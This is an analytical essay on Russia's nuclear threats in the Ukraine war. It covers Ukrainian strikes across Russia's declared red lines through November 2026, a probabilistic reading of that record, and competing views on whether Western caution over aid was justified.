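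The countries that impose sanctions produce more than half of the world's output, but Russia could trade with the rest. Its trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024. India bought almost no Russian oil before the war, but came to rely on Russia for more than a third of its oil imports. Discounts were part of the reason both countries bought from Russia. Washington can punish these buyers, but doing so also hurts the United States. In August 2025 Trump added a 25 percent tariff to Indian goods because of Russian oil, and India went on buying. He put no such tariff on China, which bought more Russian oil than India and had shown that spring that it could withhold the rare-earth minerals American factories need.

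Nuclear weapons have little to do with this limit. A state without them could also escape some sanctions by selling something that other large countries want. Iran has sold oil to China for years despite American sanctions.

Sanctions are also slow to affect an army that pays its soldiers and most of its suppliers in roubles. They make imported machinery more expensive and reduce the budget, but the government decides who bears the loss, and Putin has protected military spending at the expense of almost everything else. The Russian interior ministry was short of 212,000 staff in spring 2026, partly because of low pay, while the government planned to spend 50 trillion roubles on the war over the next three years, according to the Macedonian news site Denar.

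Supporters answer that sanctions were never likely to end the war alone, and that Russia would have had more money and better weapons without them. They are very probably right, and a richer, better-armed Russia might have taken more of Ukraine or been able to fight for longer. But the bigger purpose of sanctions was to change Putin's mind, and for that the losses had to outweigh what he hoped to gain. In Powell's terms, his cost of backing down may be very high, since his rule could depend on the war, and a slower economy is easier for him to accept than defeat.

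## Ukrainian attacks across Russia's declared limits

Ukraine has tested Russia's nuclear threats more directly than any Western government. It has retaken land that Russia annexed, occupied part of a Russian region and bombed sites that belong to Russia's nuclear forces. Each of these acts seemed to cross a limit set in Russian speeches or doctrine, although few of those limits were precise.

| When | What Ukraine did | Declared limit | Western part or objection | Russian response |
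|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | Retook Lyman and Kherson city | Russia would defend annexed land by all means | Weapons and targeting help; American warnings to Moscow | Retreat, then heavier bombing of cities |
| From August 2022 | Struck bases in Crimea and, three times by mid-2025, its bridge | Medvedev promised "Judgement Day" for an attack on Crimea | Western missiles against bases, none known against the bridge | Missile attacks on the power grid and on Odesa |
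| May 2024 | Sent drones against two early-warning radars | Doctrine covered attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response | Washington objected | No open retaliation |
| August 2024 to spring 2025 | Occupied part of Kursk region | Russia would defend its territory by all means | Western vehicles and rockets; Washington had no warning | Conventional counterattack with North Korean troops |
| June 2025 | Hit strategic bombers on their airfields | The same clause as for the radars | White House denied knowing in advance | Large drone and missile attack |
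| 2026 | Struck a missile factory, refineries and Moscow | New doctrine covered massive air attacks across the border | Washington objected to the refinery strikes | Threat to bomb government offices in Kyiv |
| 16–19 November 2026 | Brought down a road section of the Crimean Bridge | New doctrine covered threats to territorial integrity | Weapons made in Ukraine | Putin ruled out a truce on energy and shipping |

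### Annexed land and Crimea

Putin's clearest limit concerned the four regions he annexed on 30 September 2022. He said that their people were becoming Russian citizens "forever" and that Russia would defend its land with all its means, according to Reuters' *Extracts from Putin's speech at annexation ceremony* (2022). OSW's *Russia announces the annexation of four regions of Ukraine* (2022) reports that he also called the annexation irreversible. Ukraine retook Lyman the next day and Kherson city six weeks later. It has now retaken more than half of the land Russia seized after February 2022, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 19, 2025* (2025). Most of that land lies around Kyiv and Kharkiv, which Russia never annexed, so the figure overstates how far Ukraine has crossed this limit.

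Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, argues in *The limits of nuclear threats* (2026) that Russia annexed these regions to make their loss look like a threat to the state's existence, which was then the condition in Russian doctrine for using nuclear weapons in a conventional war. He thinks the attempt was weak because almost no other country, even among Russia's friends, recognised the annexation. He sees the 2024 change of doctrine, which added threats to territorial integrity, as a sign that Russian leaders knew this, but he doubts that the new wording strengthens the case for defending the annexed land with nuclear weapons.

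Attacking Crimea, which Russia has held since 2014, looked more dangerous. Medvedev made his "Judgement Day" threat in July 2022, and explosions at Russian bases there began the following month. On 8 October a truck bomb on the Crimean Bridge killed four people. Two days later Russia launched missiles at power plants and cities across Ukraine. Putin said Russia's responses would match the scale of the threats it faced, as Enikos' *Ο Πούτιν απειλεί με «σκληρή απάντηση»* reports. In December he was still using the bridge attack to justify strikes on the power grid, according to Playtech.ro's *Putin recunoaște atacurile masive asupra Ucrainei și face un anunț cutremurător*. Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that Moscow had ordered the missile attacks several days before the truck exploded. If that is right, Putin had already chosen to escalate and used the bridge attack as an excuse.

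In July 2023 Ukrainian naval drones destroyed part of the Crimean Bridge's road span and killed a couple in their car. Russia described its next missile attacks on Odesa as retaliation. It also left the agreement that had let Ukraine export grain by sea, though Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov denied that the bridge attack was the reason. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, set off underwater explosives at the bridge's supports. By then Russia was bombing Ukraine so heavily that nobody could identify a separate response to the attack.

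### Radars and Kursk

On 23 May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station near Armavir in southern Russia, and a few days later a drone targeted another near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from the front. These radars detect incoming ballistic missiles. Russia relies heavily on them because it has few early-warning satellites, and losing them would give it less time to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Russian leaders could see an attack on them as preparation for a nuclear strike by the United States.

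An American official told *The Washington Post* that the United States was concerned because the stations had not supported the war and Russia might think that someone was targeting its nuclear deterrent. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used them to track Ukrainian drones and missiles. That is doubtful for drones, which fly too low for this kind of radar to track, but more plausible for ballistic missiles such as ATACMS. Russia did not openly retaliate. Ukraine is not known to have repeated the attacks that year, so this is one of the few cases in which an American objection may have worked.

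Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024 without telling its partners in advance. By the end of the month, its army chief claimed control of almost 1,300 square kilometres. No foreign army had occupied Russian land since the Second World War. Two weeks into the operation, Zelensky said that the "naive, illusory" idea of red lines had collapsed. He said Ukraine had kept the plan secret because many partners would have said it crossed Russia's strictest limit. Entous later reported in *The New York Times* that American officers in Wiesbaden felt betrayed because Ukraine had used Western equipment for an operation they had not agreed to.

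Putin called the invasion of Kursk a large-scale provocation, and his security service declared a "counter-terrorist operation", which made it sound like a police matter. Russia evacuated more than 100,000 people and took until spring 2025 to drive the Ukrainians out of nearly all the region, with the help of more than 10,000 North Korean soldiers. Putin had good reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine held a small rural area, he could expect to get it back, and any nuclear strike would have hit Russian soil or widened the war. Kursk shows that an invasion of Russia doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use, but it is weaker evidence about an invasion that Russia could not defeat.

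### Bombers, factories and mass drone attacks

On 1 June 2025 the SBU launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, including one in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. Kellogg, Trump's envoy, warned that the risk rises when a country attacks part of its opponent's nuclear forces. Putin told Trump on the phone that he would have to respond forcefully, as Semafor's *Putin questions peace talks after accusing Ukraine of 'organizing terrorist attacks'* (2025) reported. He also asked how anyone could negotiate with people who relied on terror, but the same day Peskov said the talks would continue.

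Russia's main response came on 6 June, when it launched more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles. Ukraine had counted 472 drones on the night before the attack on the bombers, so Russia's retaliation was about the size of its ordinary raids.

In February 2026 Ukraine fired its own Flamingo cruise missiles at the Votkinsk plant, about 1,230 kilometres from the border. Its general staff said the plant builds Yars intercontinental missiles, Bulava submarine-launched missiles and the Iskanders that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. The blog post *Crossing Putin's Red Lines* (2026) asked whether Putin might treat the attack as an excuse to use nuclear weapons, since Russia's new doctrine allows their use after an attack on critical nuclear facilities. Putin did not use them, and the doctrine fits the case poorly because damage to a factory delays new missiles but does not stop Russia from firing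 the ones it has.

By May Ukrainian drones were regularly reaching Moscow. On 25 May Lavrov told the American secretary of state that Russia would begin "systematic and continuous" strikes on decision-making centres in Kyiv, and his ministry advised foreign governments to evacuate their diplomats. This account comes from an open letter by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, which *Немецкие войска и украинские дроны в Прибалтике* (2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru, summarises. Sachs used the warning to argue for a negotiated peace. Lavrov threatened more conventional bombing, which everyone knew Russia could do.

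On 17 November Russia claimed to have shot down 1,441 drones over 22 regions in one night, beating a record of 1,336 from the day before, according to Axadle's *Ukraine Strikes Bridge Linking Russia and Crimea in Unprecedented Attack*. On any reasonable reading of "massive", that night met the condition in the doctrine's clause on air attack. Medvedev's November article is contradictory about what should follow. In the extracts published by Kommersant, he wrote that the president is obliged to use nuclear weapons when one of the doctrine's scenarios occurs. But he also wrote that some had formally occurred already, that the president weighs the real harm against the response, and that the doctrine serves largely to warn an enemy of the possible consequences of crossing a red line. So by his own account, Russia has already let such scenarios pass without a nuclear strike.

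### The Crimean Bridge in November 2026

Ukraine attacked the bridge three times between 16 and 19 November. The SBU says the operation took about a month and had seven stages, beginning with the destruction of air defences around the strait (Interfax-Ukraine's *Kerch Strait Bridge road section destroyed, railway section damaged*). On the night of 17 November a road arch collapsed into the water, and two people died, according to Crimea's Russian-installed governor. The SBU credits Palianytsia missile drones, while Kyiv Independent's *'We will not negotiate'* credits a Flamingo missile; both weapons are Ukrainian. Ukraine also partly avoided American limits on its communications by using an Israeli satellite provider, HiSKY, while restrictions on Starlink were in force (UA.News' *British intelligence has assessed the consequences of Ukraine's three strikes*).

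British intelligence judged that one railway track probably still worked after the third attack on the bridge. Wreckage in the channel trapped ships in the Sea of Azov. Russia can still supply Crimea through the occupied land along that sea, so the damage matters less militarily than it would have in 2022. The political loss is larger because Putin himself opened the bridge in 2018 as a symbol of Russia's hold on the peninsula.

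Putin responded on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the day he joined Trump and Xi in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. He said that Russia would no longer consider a truce covering energy sites and Black Sea shipping. He also promised retaliation "far more painful" than the damage to the bridge, and mentioned precision weapons but not nuclear ones. Yeni Şafak's *Putin says Russia won't negotiate ceasefire after Crimean Bridge attacks* reports that he insisted the bridge was purely civilian and said he had personally forbidden the army to move equipment or ammunition over it. Ukraine's general staff calls the bridge the main supply route to the south.

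Ukraine may have lost little by refusing a truce. The Kyiv Independent's source on the Abu Dhabi talks said that the Russian delegation had already shown little interest in an energy ceasefire. Russia also hit Kyiv's Northern Bridge with at least three Iskander missiles on the night the arch fell, too early to be a response to Putin's loss. The Northern Bridge withstood the attack. According to a Meduza analysis summarised in Fakti.bg's *Putin promises an even more powerful strike*, Russia would have to disable most of the nearly 20 bridges over the Dnipro at once to cut the country in two. Putin's promise of something more painful may therefore mean more attacks on power and heating, which Russia has stepped up since.

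### The argument that the threats were bluff

ISW has argued for years that Russia moves its limits whenever someone crosses them. *Putin threatens West, but keeps shifting his "red lines"* (Diakonov, 2024) quotes the institute as saying that Putin threatened severe retaliation over rocket artillery, tanks, warplanes and strikes into Russia, then "constantly shifted the goalposts" when Western governments went ahead. Ukraine had also been firing Western missiles at Crimea, which Putin calls Russian, long before he warned against using them on "Russian territory". Medvedev made 57 nuclear threats in the first year of the invasion, according to LB.ua's *ІSW* (2026). At that rate, Western governments can learn very little from a threat, because Medvedev makes one whether or not anything has changed.

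Andreas Umland, a German political scientist, and Mariana Budjeryn, a nuclear historian, published a fuller argument in Nowa Europa Wschodnia the day before the bridge fell. They think Russia's threats slowed Western aid but had little direct effect on Ukraine, which has crossed one supposed red line after another for more than four years. Nuclear states have also lost wars to weaker opponents without using their weapons, as France did in Algeria, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina fought Britain over the Falklands in 1982, although Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons.

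In Fakti.bg's *Even when pushed to the wall, Putin will not dare*, Umland stresses that Algeria was legally part of France and home to about a million French people, which makes it the best parallel to the regions Russia annexed. But Algeria's rebels could not bomb French missile factories or nuclear bombers. The 1973 war, which Egypt and Syria started against nuclear-armed Israel, is a doubtful example too, because they may have run a larger risk than they knew. According to an eyewitness account published by the historian Avner Cohen, Israeli defence minister Moshe Dayan suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration early in the war, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused.

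Umland also argues that Moscow would lose more than it gained from a nuclear strike, since Ukrainians might fight on and Russia would lose foreign support. EPIK's *Could nuclear Russia lose its war in Ukraine?* (2026) concludes that Moscow will not break the nuclear taboo as long as it believes the losses would exceed the gains. His argument therefore depends on what Putin believes, which could change. According to Glavcom's *Німецький політолог пояснив, чому Кремль не наважується на ядерний удар*, Budjeryn suggested in 2024 that Russia might be more likely to use nuclear weapons when it was winning, because a strike could then force a surrender. If she is right, Ukraine's attacks might even lower the risk.

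### The argument that the risk is growing

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, predicted in March 2022 that nuclear escalation would become a danger if the campaign started to look like a military catastrophe for Russia. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt later gave similar warnings. Umland answers that neither Ukraine nor its partners ever planned a catastrophic defeat, such as a march on Moscow. But Posen was warning about how the war looks to Putin, who may see the loss of Crimea as a catastrophe even if Kyiv sees it as the return of its own land.

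Stulberg warns that even without a great defeat, Russia's accumulated bomber losses from small attacks might persuade the Kremlin that a preventive nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons was worth the risk. None of these attacks resembles the surprise first strike that Cold War planners feared, but drones and sabotage have blurred the line between a conventional attack and one on Russia's nuclear forces. He expects the pressure to increase as Russia's neighbours acquire cheap long-range missiles of their own. His argument does not depend on whether the earlier threats were sincere, because Putin could have been bluffing in 2022 and be serious in 2027.

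*Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), an article by the Estonian research centre ICDS, connects the two positions. It argues that Russia's vague threats worked at first because Western governments could not rule out a loss of control. The threats weakened as governments saw the same pattern repeat and Russia avoided steps that might have revived the fear, such as a visible change in its nuclear deployments. This account omits the weapons Russia said it sent to Belarus. The article warns that lost credibility creates a new danger, because opponents become more willing to test where Russia's real limit is. If Russia does have one, they may discover it only by crossing it.

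### What ten quiet crossings can prove

The table contains ten crossings, counting the three earlier attacks on the bridge separately from the strikes on bases in Crimea. If each crossing had independently carried a 2 percent risk of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all ten without it would have been 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. A record without nuclear use would therefore be likely even if every crossing had been dangerous.

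| Risk at each crossing | Chance of no nuclear use in ten crossings |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 2% | 82% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 26% | 5% |

The record counts against the highest estimates. If each crossing had carried a risk of 26 percent or more, ten in a row without nuclear war would have been very unlikely. But the record does little to distinguish a 2 percent risk from zero. Someone who began by thinking these two equally likely should now put the chance of zero risk at 55 percent. Ukraine would need 149 crossings without nuclear war before a 2 percent risk became as implausible as a 26 percent risk is after ten. A 2 percent risk is not small, since over ten crossings it adds up to an 18 percent chance of nuclear war.

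The risk may also have changed along the way. If it started at 0.5 percent and rose by half a point each time, the chance of ten quiet crossings would be 76 percent, close to the 82 percent for a constant 2 percent risk. But the eleventh crossing would carry a risk of 5.5 percent. The record therefore cannot refute Stulberg, or the opposite idea that each quiet crossing makes the next one safer because both sides get used to it.

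Counting every drone as a separate crossing would not add much evidence, because Putin does not make a new decision about nuclear weapons each time a drone crosses the border. The crossings were also not a random sample, since Ukraine and its partners tended to try the steps they thought safest. The CIA's highest estimate of the risk of nuclear use in 2022 was for a Ukrainian breakthrough that threatened Crimea. No Ukrainian army has come close to retaking the peninsula, so the ten crossings that passed without nuclear use are very little guide to what Russia would do in that case.

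## How much of the restraint nuclear fear explains

Ukraine's crossings of Russian limits provide little evidence about the true nuclear risk, but fear can change policy whether or not it is accurate. Writers on Western aid disagree about how much fear changed policy and whether that fear was reasonable. A person can believe both that Russia's threats held the West back and that the West was right to heed them.

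### The view that the threats worked

The strongest claim comes from Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, which argued in a 2023 paper that Russia had got Western governments to stop managing escalation and start avoiding it. A government that manages escalation accepts some risk and tries to make its opponent worry too, while one that avoids escalation considers only what might provoke Russia. According to the paper, Western politicians had come to fear the word "escalation" itself, so Moscow could trigger that fear whenever it liked. Chatham House argued that this led to a "too little, just in time" supply of weapons, which prolonged the war, mostly at Ukraine's expense.

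As evidence, the paper observes that Russia had escalated when it suited its own war aims or when it was failing to achieve them, not in response to each new Western weapon. It also cites Nigel Gould-Davies, a Russia specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who argues that people debating red lines consider what Russian escalation would do to the West but forget the dangers it would create for Russia. The paper calls nuclear weapons "the primary reason" why Western powers tolerated the atrocities in Ukraine. It adds that if nuclear intimidation succeeds, other aggressive states will copy it and more of them will want the bomb, so yielding might be the riskiest course.

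Idarand, writing for the Estonian research centre ICDS in January 2025, similarly argues that Western governments imposed red lines on themselves and that Ukraine suffered for their caution. He says Russia's nuclear signalling created enough uncertainty to deter "much more decisive and timely support", though most of the weapons eventually arrived. He also suggests that Moscow kept its nuclear doctrine in the news because it had noticed how closely Western officials read such documents.

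To prove the charge of self-deterrence, a critic has to show that fear caused the delays and that the fear was excessive. Officials' statements and the order of events can help show whether fear was the cause. Whether it was excessive depends on the size of the risk, which nobody knows. Chatham House itself accepts a "non-zero chance" that Putin might order a nuclear strike on Ukraine. It argues that the chance was much smaller than most people assumed, and that blunter warnings to Moscow would have reduced it further.

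### The view that they slowed aid without stopping it

Janice Gross Stein's *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, written in summer 2023, reaches a more moderate conclusion. By then Washington and its allies had sent or promised Ukraine much that had been off limits in February 2022, so Russia's threats had failed to stop aid from growing. But Stein finds that they limited its scope and pace. She acknowledges that this is a counterfactual inference, since nobody can know what Washington would have sent if Russia had made no threats. She bases it on conversations with officials, who told her that Russia's nuclear power made restraint important. Officials may describe their caution as more deliberate than it was, but in 2023 they had little reason to invent a fear that made them look weak.

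She attributes Ukraine's shortage of shells and missiles partly to Western strategy, but more to Ukraine using them faster than a run-down arms industry could replace them. Shortages and the need for training would have slowed deliveries anyway, but they don't explain the refusal to send missiles that could reach Russia, which she attributes directly to Biden's policy of restraint.

Allison, who studied three years of official statements, agrees that the threats had "some success" in constraining aid, but denies that they set the limits of the risk Western governments would accept. He thinks those governments paid more attention to changes in Russia's nuclear forces than to what Russian officials said. He quotes the Russian analyst Sergei Markov, who said the Americans had cut Russia's big red lines into dozens of thin threads so that they could cross them bit by bit.

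Allison judges American policy more harshly than Stein does. He calls it overcautious, certainly from early 2023, and thinks it let Russia turn the war into a war of attrition that favoured the larger country. He would have preferred a rule of increasing support whenever Russian forces advanced. He also suspects that the Biden administration wanted to keep Ukraine from clearly losing, rather than help it win, in addition to avoiding a war with Russia and denying it an excuse to use a nuclear weapon. If he is right, Washington may have held some weapons back because it wanted a limited result rather than because it feared Russia's reaction to them. Allison admits that nobody can establish the causes without the records of the decisions, which governments have not released.

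### Factories, budgets and votes

Some analysts think the West had much less to give than its wealth suggested. In *Smart Weapons, Dumb Assumptions*, Betz and Smith (2025) argue that Western armies spent three decades preparing for short wars with precise weapons and neglected mass. They claim that Russia makes artillery shells at about three times the rate of the whole West, and more armoured vehicles, drones and missiles than all of NATO. Their essay is a polemic with second-hand figures, and it sometimes overstates its case. For example, they complain that the United States makes only twelve SM-3 interceptors a year, but the SM-3 is a naval missile that nobody planned to send to Ukraine. Their shell ratio, though, is close to the 2024 NATO estimates.

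Biden gave the same reason for one of his most disputed decisions. In July 2023, a shortage of ordinary shells led him to send cluster shells, which he had held back for months. Cluster shells scatter small bomblets that can kill civilians years later, and more than 100 countries, including most US allies, have banned them. Biden told CNN that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells and that the United States was "low on it" too.

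Domestic politics caused the largest gap in American aid. Biden asked Congress for about $61 billion for Ukraine in October 2023, and Congress approved it only in April 2024. House Republicans wanted tougher measures on the Mexican border first, and some opposed the spending altogether. Ukrainian gunners rationed their shells that winter, and in February Ukraine lost the town of Avdiivka. Factories could not have made up the whole shortage in time, but American depots held shells that the army could not give away without money to replace them.

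Nuclear fear and domestic politics also overlap. Some members of Congress who opposed the aid objected to its cost and also warned of a third world war. Allison notes that in February 2024, while the aid was stalled in Congress, Zelensky publicly promised never to use his partners' weapons outside occupied Ukrainian land, because he worried about how Congress saw the risk of escalation. A Russian threat can therefore influence an American decision through voters and legislators even if the president ignores it.

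### The view that restraint was sound

Stein also gives the fullest academic defence of restraint. She argues that critics of the Biden administration assume they know Putin's intentions, which hardly anyone has the access to know. In early 2022 many analysts argued that invading Ukraine would be irrational and that Putin was only bargaining, but he invaded anyway. Stein finds the similar argument that he would never use a nuclear weapon, because the diplomatic and domestic damage would be too great, persuasive but no safer to rely on.

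She also argues that restraint may be part of why Russia never escalated against NATO, so the lack of escalation doesn't show that restraint was unnecessary. Russian commanders have not attacked supply convoys in NATO countries, partly because their forces are weaker than NATO's and partly because Washington told them from the start that it would not fight unless Russia attacked first. If NATO had looked ready to join the war anyway, Russia would have had less reason to spare the convoys.

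Stein's other argument comes from psychology. Experiments show that people who face a sure loss become more willing to gamble to avoid it. When Ukraine pushed the Russian army back in autumn 2022, Putin accepted the domestic risk of calling up 300,000 men. A more sudden defeat might have led him to accept a larger risk. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, specialists on the Russian military whom Stein quotes, similarly complain that American planners assume the United States can fight conventional wars against nuclear powers whose survival may be at stake. The planners don't explain how they would keep those wars conventional.

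General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, gave the official version of this defence when he said that escalation was on his mind every day because the Russians "have the capability to destroy humanity". Caution included talking to Russia as well as withholding weapons. In autumn 2022 Milley telephoned Gerasimov, and the two generals went through the conditions in which Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use. Stein thinks the call reduced the uncertainty somewhat. William Burns, the CIA director, said Washington had to weigh the threats carefully without being intimidated by them.

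The defence of restraint also has a weakness, because it is hard to disprove. If Russia doesn't escalate, supporters of the policy can credit restraint, and if Russia did escalate, they could say there had been too little of it. Stein avoids this problem by admitting that there is no direct evidence of Russia's intentions, so she cannot say with confidence that the policy deterred anything. Her argument supports the need for some limits better than it justifies each delay, and she grants that moving slowly did continuing harm to Ukraine.

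### Suppliers who faced the same threats

All of Ukraine's suppliers faced the same Russian arsenal, so differences between them must have other causes. Britain sent Storm Shadow in 2023 and Germany still refuses to send Taurus, though Russia made similar threats against both countries. Medvedev claimed that Russia could lawfully strike the German factories that make Taurus. In May 2024 Russia threatened to hit British military targets inside and outside Ukraine if Ukrainians fired British weapons into Russia. Britain had earlier ignored Putin's warning, which Idarand records, that Russia would treat British depleted-uranium shells as weapons with a nuclear component.

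Britain and France may worry less than Germany because they have nuclear weapons and could retaliate for themselves, but that doesn't explain the support from countries without nuclear weapons. Italy also supplied Storm Shadow, as the British defence secretary, Grant Shapps, let slip in April 2024. Poland and the Baltic states are closer to Russia than Germany is, and they have pressed hardest for more aid.

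German politics fits the pattern better. In an ARD poll in March 2024, 61 percent of Germans opposed sending Taurus and 29 percent were in favour. Scholz belonged to a party with a strong peace movement. His successor, Merz, came from the rival party and had sounded willing to send the missile, but he now governs together with Scholz's party. Nuclear fear still matters, since fear of Russia is presumably one reason so many Germans opposed the delivery. But the same threat had a much larger effect in one country than in another, so one cannot predict what a government will do from the nuclear danger alone.

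American officials told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that they asked of each weapon whether Ukraine needed it, whether Ukraine could use it, whether the United States had it, and how Russia would respond. Only the last question concerns escalation. Ukraine could not yet use the F-16, and the United States had hardly any Patriot interceptors. But in 2022 Ukraine wanted ATACMS and had crews who could fire it, and the US Army had at least some to spare, since it sent old ones a year later. That leaves the Russian response as the main obstacle to sending ATACMS in 2022.

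Allison's account supports this reading. In early 2023 Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, reportedly told a group of experts that a Ukrainian campaign to retake Crimea would be a red line for Putin. Washington hesitated to send ATACMS missiles partly because Ukraine was unlikely to promise not to fire them at the peninsula. This specific worry eased as Ukraine hit Crimea with other weapons and Russia kept its response conventional.

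### Opponents without nuclear weapons

The West's responses to earlier invasions offer some evidence of how much nuclear fear restrains it. After Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States sent more than 500,000 troops to the Gulf, though it had no treaty to defend Kuwait. When nuclear-armed Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, the United States sent humanitarian aid but no combat troops. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Kuwait had oil and the United Nations had authorised the United States to act there. Also, when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Americans had just left Afghanistan after 20 years and had little appetite for another war.

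A closer match came in April 2024, when Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night and American, British and French forces helped shoot them down. Russia was sending drones of the same Iranian design against Ukraine almost every night, so Zelensky asked why his country could not have the same protection. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, spoke of "different conflicts, different airspace, different threat picture". David Cameron, then Britain's foreign secretary, said more plainly that NATO forces must not engage Russian troops directly, to avoid a wider European war.

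Israel is a closer partner of the United States than Ukraine is, and defending it for one night is easier than patrolling over Ukraine for years. Russian air defences are also much better than Iran's. But the three governments could have offered to shoot down drones over western Ukraine, far from most of those defences, and they did not. Cameron could have cited a shortage of aircraft or missiles but talked about war with Russia instead, which is good evidence that fear of such a war was the reason.

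The case that nuclear fear kept Western troops out of Ukraine is weaker than it looks, because governments may never have wanted to send them. CSIS says that Russian threats may have kept NATO out early in the war, but that NATO may never have been willing to fight there, in which case the threats deterred nothing. Cameron also spoke of a wider war in general. Even a conventional war with Russia would have killed thousands of NATO soldiers, and that prospect might have been enough to keep NATO out.

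### Two presidents and the volume of aid

Aid to Ukraine rose when Russia's nuclear threats were most intense, which suggests that nuclear fear did not govern the total amount. The threats peaked between August and October 2022. The Kiel Institute found that new aid pledged in the same months of 2023, when Russia was threatening much less, was almost 90 percent lower than in 2022. By then governments had already made their big pledges, and both Congress and the EU were arguing about money. In late 2024, after Russia had issued its new nuclear doctrine and fired the Oreshnik missile, Biden hurried to spend the remaining aid funds before he left office.

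Russia's arsenal was the same in February 2025 as it had been in December 2024, yet new American aid fell to almost nothing after Trump returned to office, because he wanted Europe to pay and Ukraine to negotiate. Trump does react to nuclear threats. In summer 2025, Medvedev wrote that Trump's ultimatums were a step towards war and alluded to Russia's system for automatic nuclear retaliation, and Trump announced that he had moved two nuclear submarines closer to Russia. Allison takes this as a sign that Trump will remain very sensitive to such language. But Trump had already cut the aid by then, whereas Biden had answered Russian threats with warnings and kept sending weapons.

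Totals in euros don't show what the money bought. A government that is afraid of Russia can send more howitzers and fewer missiles and still raise its total. The totals therefore count against the idea that fear reduced the amount of aid, but the evidence on individual weapons shows that fear changed the kind of aid.

### What the public would risk

Leaders might also hold back because their voters are afraid. Survey experiments can measure this better than ordinary polls because researchers vary the risk at random and see whether the answers change. *At Any Cost* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2023) reports an experiment in Ukraine in July 2022 that asked 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between pairs of imaginary war strategies. The strategies varied randomly in how many soldiers and civilians would die, how likely a Russian nuclear strike would be, how much territory Ukraine would hold, and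 whether it would keep its political independence.

Respondents, who were themselves at risk from a nuclear strike on Ukraine, strongly preferred strategies that kept the country independent and restored its territory, even when a concession would have lowered the expected deaths or the risk of a strike. This helps explain why Kyiv crossed Russian limits that worried Washington. But people may be braver when answering questions about a hypothetical strategy than they would be in a real crisis. The survey also took place in July, and the threat was more serious two and a half months later.

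The experiment doesn't measure opinion in the countries that supply the weapons, where people may weigh the same risk differently because they would gain less from a Ukrainian victory than Ukrainians would and might suffer just as much in a general nuclear war. Ordinary polls suggest that the type of weapon matters to them. In January 2023, before Scholz released the Leopard tanks, ARD found 46 percent of Germans in favour of sending them and 43 percent against. Fourteen months later, Germans opposed sending Taurus missiles by about two to one. Taurus could reach Moscow and the Leopard could not, so the shift is consistent with fear of escalation. But by then Scholz had spent months warning people about the missile, and Germans may also have grown tired of the war, and a poll can't separate these influences.

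### Whether earlier aid would have changed the war

The critics' case depends on how the war would have gone if Ukraine had received the same weapons sooner and in larger numbers. The failed offensive of summer 2023 is the best test of this. Ukraine attacked in June with newly formed brigades and Western tanks, expecting to cut the land route to Crimea, but advanced only a few kilometres in most places.

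In December 2023, *The Washington Post* reconstructed the planning of that year's counteroffensive. American officers wanted Ukraine to attack in mid-April and concentrate its forces in one direction. Ukraine waited until June, partly for weapons and training, and split its forces between three directions. In one of the main assault brigades, about 70 percent of the soldiers had no combat experience. Russia had spent the winter digging trenches and laying mines. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, reported that the Russians had extended their minefields from the standard depth of 120 metres to as much as 500.

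Some of these problems had little to do with nuclear fear. A Ukrainian official told the *Post* that the brigades had received only about 15 percent of the mine-clearing equipment they had asked for. Russia had not made nuclear threats over such equipment, so the shortage must have come from thin stocks and poor planning. Ukraine itself chose the three-way split. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that new weapons rarely decide battles by themselves, and that attackers have struggled against deep, well-manned defences since the First World War.

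The lack of ATACMS did matter. In the first weeks of the offensive, Russian attack helicopters flew from fields behind the front and destroyed armoured vehicles stuck in the minefields. The airfield at Berdiansk was beyond the range of Ukraine's HIMARS rockets. Ukraine had a small number of Storm Shadow missiles, but their single heavy warhead is better suited to bunkers than to helicopters parked across a field. By the time the first ATACMS arrived in October, the offensive had stalled. Ukraine fired them at Berdiansk and Luhansk and claimed to have destroyed nine helicopters at the two airfields. This is the clearest example of Washington's caution hurting Ukraine, because the United States had the old missiles in stock all along. Even if they had arrived earlier, Russia could have moved the helicopters further back after the first strike, and the mines would still have been there.

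Western tanks would have helped Ukraine more in autumn 2022 than they did later, because the Russian line was thin and the new fortifications in the south hardly existed. A few brigades equipped with them might have turned the Russian retreat into a rout. Ukraine had been asking for such tanks since March, and crews could learn to use them in weeks. But the CIA's highest estimate of nuclear risk was for a Ukrainian breakthrough that threatened Crimea, so extra weapons would have carried the most nuclear risk when they were most useful to Ukraine. People who think Putin was bluffing will see the delay as a lost chance to end the war in its first year, while people who believe the intelligence will see it as a narrow escape from nuclear use.

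Even governments unafraid of Russia's nuclear threats could not have supplied enough artillery shells. In summer 2023 Ukraine was firing roughly 6,000 a day, or 180,000 a month. American factories made about 14,000 a month before the invasion and about 28,000 by that autumn. If Washington had doubled production a year earlier, the extra 14,000 a month would have covered a little more than two days of Ukraine's firing each month. The EU promised a million shells by March 2024 and delivered about half of them on time.

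Governments could have ordered more shells in spring 2022. New production lines take one to two years to build, so the shells would have arrived in time for the winter of 2023–24, when Ukraine was rationing them. Russia's threats did not prevent such orders, since a government can buy shells for its own army without provoking anyone. Governments did not order more because finance ministries expected a short war and manufacturers wanted long contracts before investing.

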